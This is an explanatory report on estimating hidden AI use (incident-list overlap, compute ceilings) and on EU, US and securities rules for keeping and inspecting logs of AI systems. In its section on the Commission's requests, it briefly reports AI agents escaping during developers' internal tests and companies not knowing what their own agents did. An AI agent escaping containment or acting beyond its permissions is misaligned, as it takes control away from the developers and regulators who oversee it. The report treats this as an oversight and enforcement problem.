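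The method gives no information about prompts or about text that stays private. It cannot distinguish a researcher who used a chatbot to correct her English from one who used it to invent the findings.

### Overlapping lists of incidents

None of these sources counts harm well. People who study harm usually start from lists of known incidents, and they can use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many incidents are on neither. Biologists developed this technique, called *capture-recapture*, to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

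As an illustration, suppose that journalists have a list of 400 incidents in which someone misused AI in a given year, and a regulator has a list of 300. After comparing them, a researcher finds that 60 incidents are on both. The regulator's list therefore caught 60 of the journalists' 400, or 15%. If it caught 15% of all incidents, its 300 entries imply a total of 2,000:

total = (400 × 300) / 60 = 2,000

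The two lists together contain 400 + 300 − 60 = 640 different incidents, so the estimated total of 2,000 leaves 1,360 on neither list. Allowing only for chance, the 95% interval for the total is roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

The calculation assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the second. Real lists are often not independent. If the regulator finds some of its cases by reading the newspapers, the overlap is too large and the estimate too low. Suppose there were really 4,000 incidents. Independent lists of these sizes would share about 30 of them, but if the regulator took another 30 from the press in place of 30 cases of its own, the overlap would again be 60 and the estimate 2,000.

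The two lists can also overlap less than they would by chance. Journalists may concentrate on celebrities whose images appear on social networks, while companies report mostly fraud to the regulator. If that cut the overlap to 20, the formula would give 6,000. Poor matching also inflates the estimate. If the researcher failed to recognise 10 of the 60 shared incidents because the two lists described them differently, the estimate would rise to 2,400.

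Capture-recapture estimates how many incidents both lists missed by chance. Its biggest problem for closed channels is that it leaves out incidents that had no chance of getting onto either list. If another 1,000 incidents happened on sealed networks or in firms that told nobody, the lists would still contain 400 and 300 entries with 60 in common, and the estimate would still be 2,000.

A third list helps with part of this, because a researcher can then compare each pair of lists and check whether two of them overlap more than expected, as they would if one copied from another. The estimate still excludes incidents that all three lists are bound to miss.

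### The compute ceiling

A model needs chips to run on, so the number of chips limits how much it can be used. The calculation is simple:

tokens per day = chips × tokens per second per chip × utilisation × 86,400

Utilisation is the share of time that the chips are working, and 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day. For example, 10,000 chips that each process 1,000 tokens a second, half of the time, process 10,000 × 1,000 × 0.5 × 86,400 = 4.32 × 10<sup>11</sup>, or 432 billion, tokens a day. At full utilisation they would process 864 billion, the maximum at that speed.

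Reported traffic is much larger. OpenAI (2025) said its API processes 6 billion tokens a minute, or 8.64 trillion a day. The example chips would cover 5% of that, and OpenAI would need 200,000 such chips to cover all of it. In its *Q4 earnings call*, Google reported that customers' direct use of its own models through its API exceeded 10 billion tokens a minute, up from 7 billion the quarter before. That would take about 333,000 chips.

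An outsider who knew how many chips a company had could try to estimate its hidden use by subtracting reported traffic from capacity. Suppose that OpenAI ran models on 250,000 chips. If each could process 1,000 tokens a second and ran at 50% utilisation, together they would process 10.8 trillion tokens a day. Subtracting the reported 8.64 trillion leaves 2.16 trillion, which might be internal use.

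That remainder depends almost entirely on the guess about speed. If each chip processed 700 tokens a second, 30% below the guess, the capacity would be 7.56 trillion, less than the reported traffic, and the remainder would be negative. At 1,300 tokens a second, 30% above the guess, the capacity would be 14.04 trillion and the remainder 5.4 trillion, two and a half times the original estimate. The remainder is this sensitive because an error in speed applies to the whole capacity, and the original remainder is only a fifth of that.

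An error of 30% would be small for an estimate of this kind. Large models run more slowly than small ones. Chips read a prompt much faster than they write an answer, and they can reuse a stored prompt with little computation. Utilisation changes between day and night, and the company may use some of the chips for training for a week. Subtracting the API figure from the estimate would leave a remainder that also includes idle time and ChatGPT's own traffic. Compute estimates are better suited to ruling out extreme claims. To process 5 trillion tokens a day, a company with 10,000 of these chips would have to run them nonstop at nearly six times the assumed speed.

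Even an accurate token count doesn't show how many people used a system or how many tasks they did. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* argues that such totals mostly reflect computing effort, because token consumption is growing faster than actual use. In Anthropic's June data, conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth of the median. Fifteen explanations can use as many tokens as one app, so a company's total may rise only because its users have started asking for apps.

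### Volume, purpose and harm

The methods answer different questions, so combining them does not always fill the gaps. Router data and compute estimates can agree on the number of tokens without showing how many were used for fraud. To study harm, researchers depend mainly on incident lists and what developers choose to report about misuse.

| Method | Volume | Purpose | Harm | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
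| Developers' usage studies | Exact for the products they cover, if the company publishes totals | Yes, as a model classifies it | Weak: small clusters drop out, and OpenAI's study excludes banned accounts | Most business customers, and use through cloud companies |
| Router data | Tokens and requests through the router | Broad categories, from a small sample of willing users | No | Customers who buy directly |
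| Website visits and network logs | Visits or connections | No | No | API use, and phones outside the company network |
| Payment records | Spending, which converts poorly into use | No | No | Free accounts and open-weight models |
| Surveys of firms | Share of firms, not amount of use | Only what the question asks about | No | Use that managers do not know about |
| Surveys of workers | Share of people, not amount of use | Yes, as people describe it | Admitted rule-breaking | People who conceal their use |
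| AI-written text in public documents | Minimum share of documents | Only the type of document | No | Everything that stays private |
| Overlapping incident lists | Number of incidents | No | Yes, for incidents that could reach a list | Incidents that no list could catch |
| Compute ceiling | Maximum number of tokens | No | No | Cannot separate hidden use from idle chips or training |

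## What the law requires to be logged, and by whom

So far, the law rarely requires operators to keep records of use, so outsiders have to estimate more than they would with such records. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but they cover only systems the Act classes as high-risk and do not apply until December 2027. Even then, companies will have to keep logs only to the extent that these are "under their control", so the rules' effect on closed channels will depend on what that phrase covers.

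### Which systems are high-risk

The Act classifies a system as high-risk mainly by its purpose, not by how capable the model is. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, sets out two ways for a system to qualify. The system can be a product, or a safety component of a product, that EU safety law already covers and that an outside body must assess before sale, as with many medical devices. Or it can serve a purpose listed in Annex III. The National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.

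A system with a listed purpose can avoid the label if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider decides this itself, but must document its reasoning and register the system. The exception does not apply to systems that profile people, meaning they automatically evaluate personal traits. A program that converts CVs to a standard format would therefore probably qualify for the exception, but one that ranks applicants would not.

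Most of the use described in earlier sections falls outside this definition. A general chatbot, an image tool like Grok's or a coding agent is not high-risk just because someone could misuse it. The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models concern documentation and risk assessment, and do not require logs of what users asked.

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by product-safety law.

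### What a log must contain

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must help identify risks or substantial changes to the system, and help the provider and deployer monitor how it works. The article does not mention prompts or responses.

The EU AI Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition at a distance. The log must contain the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. If a camera system compares 10,000 faces and finds five matches, the log only has to include the five faces that matched.

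The maker of a hiring tool has more freedom over what to log. It could argue that logging the time, the model version and each applicant's score is enough. An investigator who wanted to know why the tool gave women lower scores would also need the CVs or the features the tool extracted from them.

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that even logs with full inputs and outputs fall short, because many serious failures come from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. A log might show that the tool ranked an applicant 212th and that a recruiter rejected her, but not whether the recruiter opened her CV. This is a good argument for better logs but a doubtful reading of the law, because legislators required the names of human reviewers only for biometric systems.

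Article 19 requires *providers*, who put a system on the market or into service under their own name, to keep its logs. Article 26(6), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 26*, gives *deployers*, who use the system professionally, the same duty. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep them with the records that financial law already requires. Technical documentation must be kept for 10 years, so it may be available for more than nine years after the logs are deleted.

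### What "under their control" does

The limit makes sense because a company that sells a diagnostic device to a hospital cannot keep logs that never leave the hospital. datenschutz notizen's *AI logging under the EU AI Act* describes the result as a shared obligation, in which the provider and the deployer each keep the logs they control. So nobody has to keep a log that neither of them controls.

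The Act doesn't define when an employer controls a log. The employer might have to hold a copy, or it might be enough that its contract lets it download one from the provider. On the broadest reading, it would control any log it could have created by changing a setting, such as the log that Amazon Bedrock leaves off by default. The wording counts against that reading, because the duty covers logs a system has "automatically generated", so it probably doesn't cover logs that were never switched on. Courts have not had to decide this because the duty has not started.

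Article 12 closes part of this gap by requiring high-risk systems to be able to log events, regardless of who keeps the logs. A system's instructions must also explain, where relevant, how deployers can collect, store and interpret the logs. A provider can therefore let its customers keep the logs, but it cannot lawfully sell them a high-risk system that is unable to log.

The company that trained the model may be neither provider nor deployer. Suppose a software firm rents a model from Anthropic, uses it to build a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to an employer. The software firm is the provider of the hiring tool and the employer is the deployer. Anthropic is a supplier, even though every CV passes through its model. Article 25 requires the firm and Anthropic to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the firm needs to comply. That agreement could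 cover logs, but the two companies decide its terms.

An employer could also paste CVs into an ordinary chatbot and ask for a ranking. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a general-purpose system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. The Act does not settle whether typing one request is such a change. If it is, the employer is responsible for a system whose logging it did not design, and if it isn't, the logging rules may not apply to this use at all.

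### Four set-ups

The hiring tool shows how the rules would work from December 2027 in the arrangements described earlier.

When the developer hosts the model, it keeps prompts in its abuse-monitoring log for up to 30 days and can then delete them, because the six-month minimum does not bind a company that is only a supplier. The software firm must keep the hiring tool's own log if that log is on the firm's servers, and the employer must keep any log it holds. A firm that relied on the developer's log alone would have records for at most 30 of the roughly 182 days required. The firm probably also controls answers that the developer stores for it to fetch, since it can copy them before they expire, but this is unclear. If the developer sold the hiring tool under its own name, it would be the provider and would have to keep any of the tool's logs it held for at least six months.

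Zero data retention (ZDR) leaves the developer with nothing to keep and doesn't breach the Act. The software firm's tool must still be able to log, but it is hard to say what the log should contain. If it holds only times and scores, no copy of the prompt survives, although the employer may still have the CV in its recruitment files.

An employer that stores the logs in its own cloud account controls them and must keep them for six months. The cloud company is neither provider nor deployer of the tool, so it has no duty of its own. Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, the contract requires logs to be kept for 30 days for Fable and Mythos models, so an employer that deleted everything on day 31 could meet the contract's terms and still break the law. The sealed records that this system writes may not count as logs of the hiring tool, because Anthropic's safety system creates them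 and the customer can delete them but cannot read them directly. A cautious employer would keep a separate, readable log.

An employer that builds its own ranking tool from an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines is both provider and deployer, because it puts the system into service for its own use. It therefore controls all the logs. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover the tool, because it excludes high-risk systems. If the employer instead buys a finished tool and installs it on its own servers, the seller must build in the logging and the employer must keep the logs. The law is clearest when the system runs on the employer's own machines, but nobody else holds a copy of the logs to check the employer's record against.

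| Set-up | Who must keep logs | Record that exists | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer-hosted, 30-day logs | The software firm and the employer, each for what it controls | The tool's log for six months; the developer's for up to 30 days | Whether the firm controls answers stored at the developer |
| ZDR | The software firm and the employer, as above | The tool's log only | Whether the log must include the text |
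| Logs in the customer's cloud | The employer | The tool's log, and perhaps sealed safety records | Whether sealed records count |
| Model on the customer's machines | The employer | Whatever the employer's system saves | Little in law; outsiders cannot see whether the log is complete |

It is easier for a firm to accept the duty to retain logs than to prove it has complied. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, lists proof of log retention among the common gaps it sees in smaller firms' preparations (*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*).

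### What the Act leaves out

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a private contractor runs them. So if an army and a police force use the same image-analysis system, only the army's use is exempt. Any logging duty on the classified networks described earlier has to come from other rules.

The Act also does not cover systems built and used solely for scientific research, or research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt. The maker of the hiring tool could test it on old CVs without logging anything, but would lose the exemption once it tested the tool on an employer's current applicants.

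### Data protection

The GDPR, by contrast, limits how long organisations may keep personal data and requires them to collect no more than they need, a principle called data minimisation. A hiring tool's logs consist largely of personal data, and the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless data-protection law provides otherwise.

A company might therefore argue that the GDPR lets it delete its logs early. This is a weak argument for deleting the whole log, because the GDPR allows organisations to process personal data to meet a legal duty and limits people's right to erasure for the same reason. The company would have a stronger case for leaving details such as full CVs out of the log, since a thief who stole six months of CVs would have data on about six times as many applicants as one who stole 30 days of them.

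The employer could log only an applicant number, the time, the score, the model version and the reviewer, and keep the CVs in its recruitment database. But if it deleted rejected applicants' CVs after three months, the log would show that applicant 8,114 scored 31 points, and nobody could find out why. Companies will have to align the two deletion schedules, and the Act gives no instructions for doing so.

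The Act also requires some data to be deleted. Police who use face recognition on recorded images to search for a suspect must generally ask for authorisation within 48 hours. If a judge or authority refuses, the police must stop and delete the personal data linked to that use. Deletion protects the person they searched for but destroys some of the evidence of an unauthorised search. A note of the search should survive, because police must document each use in the case file.

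### US state laws

State AI laws mostly require documents about a system, not records of its use. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require logs of what users ask. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, required deployers of high-risk systems to keep their impact assessments for at least three years after last using the system, but it did not require logs of individual uses. Legislators postponed the Act in 2025.

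Since October 2025, California's civil-rights regulations have required employers to keep the data that go into and come out of automated hiring systems for four years, eight times the EU minimum for a hiring tool. Starting in July 2027, California's 2025 law on companion chatbots will require operators to report each year how often they referred users to crisis services. Operators will need some record to produce that number, but it need not contain the conversations.

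### The broker-dealer comparison

American securities law includes a mature duty to keep records. *Broker-dealers* are firms that trade securities for customers or for themselves. Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reproduced in eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, requires them to keep every communication they send or receive that relates to their "business as such", including internal memos. They must keep these communications for three years, with easy access for the first two, and some other records for six years.

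An electronic archive must either log every change and deletion, with the time and, where applicable, the person responsible, or use storage that nobody can overwrite or erase. It must also check automatically that its storage process is complete and accurate. When the SEC first allowed optical disks, it required the second storage option, explaining in the Federal Register (1997) that it wanted records to be accessible, reliable and permanent.

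A firm may hire another company to hold its records, but it remains responsible for them. The outside company must file a written promise with the SEC, either to let the agency examine the records or, in a version meant for cloud storage, not to obstruct access to them.

| | Rule 17a-4 | EU AI Act, from December 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| What is covered | All communications relating to the firm's business as such | Events in high-risk systems |
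| Minimum period | Three years for communications | Six months, unless other law differs |
| Records on systems the firm does not control | The firm must still preserve them | No duty to keep them |
| Later changes to a record | Audit trail, or storage that prevents changes | No specific rule in Article 12 |
| Companies that store the records | Must file an undertaking with the SEC | No equivalent in the logging articles |

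The third row matters most for closed channels, as the SEC's campaign against "off-channel" messages shows. Bankers and brokers had been discussing business by text and on messaging apps that their firms did not record. The firms violated Rule 17a-4 because the messages were missing from their archives, whereas under a test like the AI Act's, they could have answered that messages on an employee's phone were not under their control.

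The SEC brought the first case in its off-channel communications sweep in December 2021. By the end of its 2024 fiscal year, it had charged more than 100 firms, with penalties of more than $2 billion, according to an SEC passage quoted in BCLP's *SEC off-channel communications enforcement sweep continues*. That averages about $20 million a firm, though one firm that reported itself paid only $600,000. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the total at nearly $3.6 billion, including penalties from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives.

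Many of the firms had suitable written policies. Mondaq's *SEC Collects $390 Million In Latest Crackdown On 'Off-Channel' Communications* reports that the SEC's head of enforcement faulted them for failing to implement those policies and check that staff complied. According to Akin's *SEC Fines 16 Firms More Than $81 Million for Off-Channel Communications*, the SEC also believed that the missing messages had probably deprived it of evidence in other investigations.

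Fines for missing records can remove a firm's incentive to lose them. Suppose a set of messages has a one-in-five chance of leading to a $50 million fine for misconduct. Losing the messages then saves the firm $10 million on average. A $20 million fine for losing them cancels that saving if the regulator catches at least half of the firms that do so. The AI Act also sets large fines for breaching these duties, up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. But a company does not breach the duty to keep a log if it lawfully arranged never to control it.

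American regulators also have a record that firms cannot quietly delete, because exchanges and brokers report their orders and trades to a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. *Letting the CAT in*, in National Law Review, describes the SEC's proposal of 20 November 2026 to run the database directly. It no longer collects personally identifying information, and its operating costs had reached nearly $250 million a year before recent cuts. An AI equivalent could hold only the number of requests in each channel. This would give outsiders the total they need to calculate coverage, but no AI law requires such a record.

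The broker-dealer rules also have drawbacks that AI lawmakers should expect. Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* points out that the phrase "business as such" has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition. A broker who asks a chatbot to draft a letter to a client must keep the letter, but it is unclear whether the prompt is also a business communication. If it is, the firm has to save a copy, even if its ZDR contract lets the developer delete the prompt.

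The industry wants a narrower rule. According to The Daily Upside's *Should the SEC Ease the Communications Rule?*, the trade group SIFMA asked the SEC to leave out trivial messages and AI-generated meeting transcripts, which it does not regard as true communications. SIFMA's *Modernizing communications and record retention rules* also proposes ending the undertakings that cloud companies file. Exempting trivial messages is reasonable, since keeping a record of "I'm running late" protects no investor. Ending the undertakings would remove a safeguard where outside companies hold the records.

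The SEC appears open to loosening its recordkeeping rules. Its 2026 agenda labels planned changes to the rules for broker-dealers and investment advisers as deregulatory. Corso (2026), in *SEC Eyes Updates To Recordkeeping Rules For Advisers*, reported on 30 November that the agency had told the White House it could soon propose lighter recordkeeping duties for advisers.

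## Who may inspect the records

An SEC examiner can ask a broker-dealer for any message in its archive, but no official has a comparable right to everything people type into AI systems. The European Commission, national authorities, vetted researchers, business customers and hired auditors each have narrower rights, most of which are useful only if someone kept the record.

### The Commission's powers over models

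The European Commission has the widest powers. Its AI Office, which enforces the AI Act, has been able to act against providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It usually starts with a request under Article 91 of the Act, which lets it ask a provider for the documents the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess compliance. It does not have to suspect a breach first, and the provider must reply.

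The AI Office can also evaluate the model itself. Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows this when the provider's answers are not enough, or when the office wants to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's source code, its weights and the machines that host it when evaluating the model. The Commission can also request every level of access that the provider gives its own employees. The access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to conduct the evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, these rules entered into force on 10 August.

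The Commission may also tell the provider to switch off any logging of the Commission's own access, as far as the evaluation requires. Otherwise the provider could read the test prompts and train the model on them, as the ARC Prize Foundation feared. But the provider then has no record of what the evaluators did.

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing access, ignoring a request or giving misleading answers. Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach.

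These powers were written for examining models and cover records of use only indirectly. The Commission could ask for logs that show how well a provider monitors its model, but it can obtain only what the developer kept. The Commission can fine a company for conduct up to five years old, and each request for information restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. An abuse-monitoring log, however, lasts 30 days. An investigator who asks in 2029 about an event in 2027 would find policies and test reports, but probably no conversations except those that a classifier had flagged.

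### Inspections of AI systems

The Digital Omnibus amended the Act to give the AI Office separate powers over finished AI systems. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* lists 2 August 2026 as their start date too. According to the European Commission's *Article 75*, the powers cover systems whose maker also made the underlying model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, and systems built into very large platforms designated under EU law. Exceptions include critical infrastructure, products under EU safety law, and some systems provided by banks, police and border authorities.

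For these systems, the AI Office can do much more than ask questions. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 75a* sets out the powers:

- Inspectors may enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its data and records, question its staff, and seal rooms and files during the inspection. They can also inspect remotely.
- If a company obstructs an inspection, national authorities must help, with the police if necessary. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge may check that the measures are not arbitrary or excessive, but may not review whether the inspection is necessary.
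- The AI Office can order a company to give access to its AI system and explain it.
- It can also order a company to retain all the data it considers necessary for checking compliance.

The office can use these powers on its own initiative or after a complaint, even before it opens a formal investigation. When it only wants information, it can make a simple request or issue a binding decision. A company may ignore a simple request, but it risks a fine if it replies with incorrect or misleading information.

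The power to order retention could matter most for closed channels, because it can stop the ordinary 30-day deletion. If the AI Office sent an order two weeks after an incident, the developer would still have the relevant entries in its default log, but after six weeks they would be gone. The effect on customers with zero data retention (ZDR) is less clear. A company can retain only what it has, and nobody has tested whether the AI Office could make a developer start saving text that it would otherwise discard. The 2025 American order that made OpenAI preserve its chats excluded ZDR customers.

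EU product-safety law also lets authorities obtain samples under a cover identity, and the European Commission's *Article 74* allows them to do so remotely for AI. An official could presumably open a chatbot account as an ordinary customer, which is useful because a model may behave differently for a known tester. But the official, like any outside tester, would see only the answers to their own prompts.

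These powers fill part of the gap in the Grok case. SpaceXAI makes both the Grok app and the model behind it, so the AI Office can supervise the standalone app whether or not platform law covers it. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover for breaches of the Act's new ban on "nudifier" systems. An inspector checking compliance could ask how often users had requested banned images from the app, a number that outsiders have never had. The power to enter premises ends at the EU's borders, so the office would need remote access or the company's cooperation to inspect servers elsewhere.

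### What the Commission has used so far

The Commission has begun with requests for information, the mildest of these tools. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mätzler is more likely to have seen the letters, because he is a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to reply, although the title Mätzler reports for the letters, "Simple request for information", could suggest that replying was optional.

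Some of the requests covered security, outside testing of models and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. As Mondaq describes them, neither set asked for records of individual use.

The summer's incidents led to more pointed questions. The Commission's executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, told journalists in Lisbon that the AI Office had written to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November to ask how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe, and which models were involved, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but Virkkunen said that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, that it had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies sometimes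 did not know what their own agents were doing.

A company can report only the incidents it has noticed, so an authority that relies solely on companies' own reports cannot count the rest.

Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in December, citing anonymous sources, that formal proceedings against both companies could begin that month or in January. It dated the Commission's questions to October, and a Commission spokesperson said that the institution had so far only sent requests for information. The Act's exemption for research before release is also an obstacle, because the incidents happened during tests. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, noted that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers them. Bloomberg's sources suggested that it might, because the breaches show a failure to assess risks during internal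 research.

Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said in September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission has also opened other sources of information, and Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on other companies' models. Whistleblowers may be particularly valuable for closed channels, since they can tell the AI Office which records exist before it asks for them.

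### National authorities

National authorities supervise most other AI systems, including the hiring tool that a software firm builds on a rented model. They will have an explicit right to logs, which the Commission's powers over models do not include. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, the provider of a high-risk system must give an authority access to its automatic logs after a reasoned request, "to the extent such logs are under their control". The right to see logs therefore has the same limit as the duty to keep them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 21*, the right begins on 2 December 2027 for systems with a listed purpose and on 2 August 2028 for those under product-safety law.

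Article 21 applies to providers, so it would not by itself give an authority access to an employer's copy of the records. The authority can instead use its general powers under the EU's product-safety rules, which Article 74 extends to everyone the Act covers, including organisations that use an AI system. An authority investigating the hiring tool would probably need both the provider's copy and the employer's.

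Authorities can also demand a provider's documentation and its training and test data. They can see source code only if they need it to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements and other checks have proved insufficient. A separate authority may do this work for banks or the police (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The inspector of a bank's AI system may therefore know the bank's business but have never examined a language model.

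An authority investigating the hiring tool may also need information about the model behind it, which the model's developer holds. If the authority cannot get this information despite all appropriate efforts, it can ask the AI Office, which must supply whatever the office considers relevant within 30 days. If the AI Office supervises the system, a national authority can ask the office to step in, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will. Logs kept for 30 days would be completely replaced during the first wait and about four times during the second. An authority that needs the developer's logs should therefore ask for a retention order at the start.

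### Platform law

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the only EU law that lets academic researchers obtain a company's internal data on risks to the public. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them. Under Article 40, a researcher applies to a national regulator, usually Ireland's because many large platforms have their European base there. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and be able to protect the data. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a request for data about systemic risks, which can include non-public data. Detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

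The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes by arguing that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets. The regulator decides, and a platform that still refuses risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. The Commission has already enforced a more limited form of this right, fining X €120 million in December 2025 partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

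Designated platforms must also pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks compliance with the DSA's duties and must have access to all relevant data and premises. The auditor then gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. The platform chooses its auditor, though the law restricts other business between them and prohibits fees that depend on the result. An auditor could have asked why none of X's risk assessments covered Grok.

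The DSA covers a chatbot inside X more clearly than a standalone AI app. Its definition of an online platform requires a service to spread users' information to the public, and a private chatbot normally shows its answer to one person. A chatbot that searches the web might instead count as a search engine. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold for the DSA's strictest rules. Even if those rules apply to the search function, it is debatable whether they cover conversations in which ChatGPT never searches the web. Researchers studying how people discuss suicide or fraud with a chatbot would need the rules to cover those conversations too.

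### Customers and their contracts

Business customers have inspection rights that do not depend on a regulator. A company that sends personal data to an AI developer under contract is normally the *controller*, which decides why and how the data are used, and the developer is its *processor*. Article 28 of the GDPR requires their contract to let the customer, or an auditor it appoints, audit and inspect the developer. The customer can use this right from the day the contract starts, without suspecting wrongdoing. A hospital could use it to check who has read its prompts and when the developer deleted them, but not to see another customer's prompts or find out whether other people misuse the model.

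In practice, few customers inspect anything. A developer with 20,000 business customers would need 80 years of 250 working days to give each one its own day on site. Contracts therefore commonly let the developer answer with an independent report, such as SOC 2, and allow an inspection only if the report leaves a reasonable question open. This is sensible for most customers, but it means that the developer pays the auditor, and the auditor answers questions that the customer did not write.

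Banks and insurers in the EU have stronger rights. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, is meant to keep financial firms running when their technology suppliers fail. If an AI service supports a critical or important function, such as fraud detection, Article 30 requires the contract to give the bank, its auditor and its financial supervisor unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit. Lighter terms apply if the bank uses the same service only to tidy up meeting notes. If an inspection would affect the rights of the supplier's other clients, the supplier and the bank can agree on other forms of assurance.

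Financial firms can also carry out *pooled audits*, in which several customers hire one team to inspect a shared supplier. If 40 banks split the cost of a €400,000 audit equally, each pays €10,000, and the supplier hosts one team instead of 40. The banks choose the questions, which makes a pooled audit more useful to them than a SOC 2 report. Under DORA's detailed rules, a bank may rely on certificates and suppliers' reports, but for critical functions it may not rely on them alone indefinitely.

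A customer whose supplier refuses an audit can complain to a data-protection authority, sue or leave. Leaving is a practical option for a bank, because DORA requires it to plan an exit from suppliers of critical functions. The EU's financial supervisors also oversee the most important suppliers directly. They published their first list in November 2025, naming 19 companies, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft. A bank that buys Claude through Amazon therefore uses a host that European supervisors can examine.

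All of these rights belong to the customer, so they do not help if the customer is misusing the model. The developer would need its own right to inspect the customer's logs.

### Auditors from outside

Some American lawmakers want private auditors to do work that the EU gives to officials. Illinois's SB 315 provides for yearly audits starting in 2028. California's legislators removed a similar audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it.

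An early version of another California bill, SB 813, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. That protection would have encouraged companies to accept scrutiny, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. The 2025 draft of AB 1405, also a California bill, would require auditors to enrol with a state agency and would let people report their misconduct. The register would help the public find out who carried out a weak audit, but it could not make the audit stronger.

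The White House accord of September 2026 also relies on outside auditors. The companies that signed it agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. Nobody can enforce these promises in court, so the companies can decide what happens if the auditor is dissatisfied.

| Who inspects | What triggers it | What it reaches | If the company refuses |
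|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, general-purpose models | A need to assess compliance; insufficient answers or systemic risk for an evaluation | Documents, information, and the model down to its weights | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| AI Office, developers' own systems and systems in designated platforms | Its own initiative or a complaint | Premises in the EU, data, records and staff; orders to retain data | Fines; help from national authorities and police |
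| National authorities, high-risk systems | A reasoned request | Logs the provider controls, from December 2027; documentation and data sets | Fines under national procedures |
| Vetted researchers, DSA | A regulator's approval | Data on systemic risks at designated platforms | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
| Yearly auditor, DSA | The calendar | The platform's compliance with its DSA duties | Fine of up to 6% of turnover |
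| Customers, GDPR and DORA | The contract | How the supplier handles that customer's data or service | Complaint, lawsuit or termination |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company's promise | What the company agrees to show | No legal penalty |

### What an audit opinion covers

An auditor's opinion applies only to the scope chosen for the audit. For AI use, the scope has at least four parts: the deployment channels, the model versions, the period and the sample of cases.

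In a SOC 2 examination, the company chooses most of the scope and writes the description of the system that the auditor examines. It must include the security criteria, but it can leave out those on availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. It can also exclude the controls of a supplier, such as the cloud company that hosts the model. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers how they worked over a period, often between three and twelve months. A "SOC 2" badge on a website does not show the report's type, the dates it covers or what the company left out.

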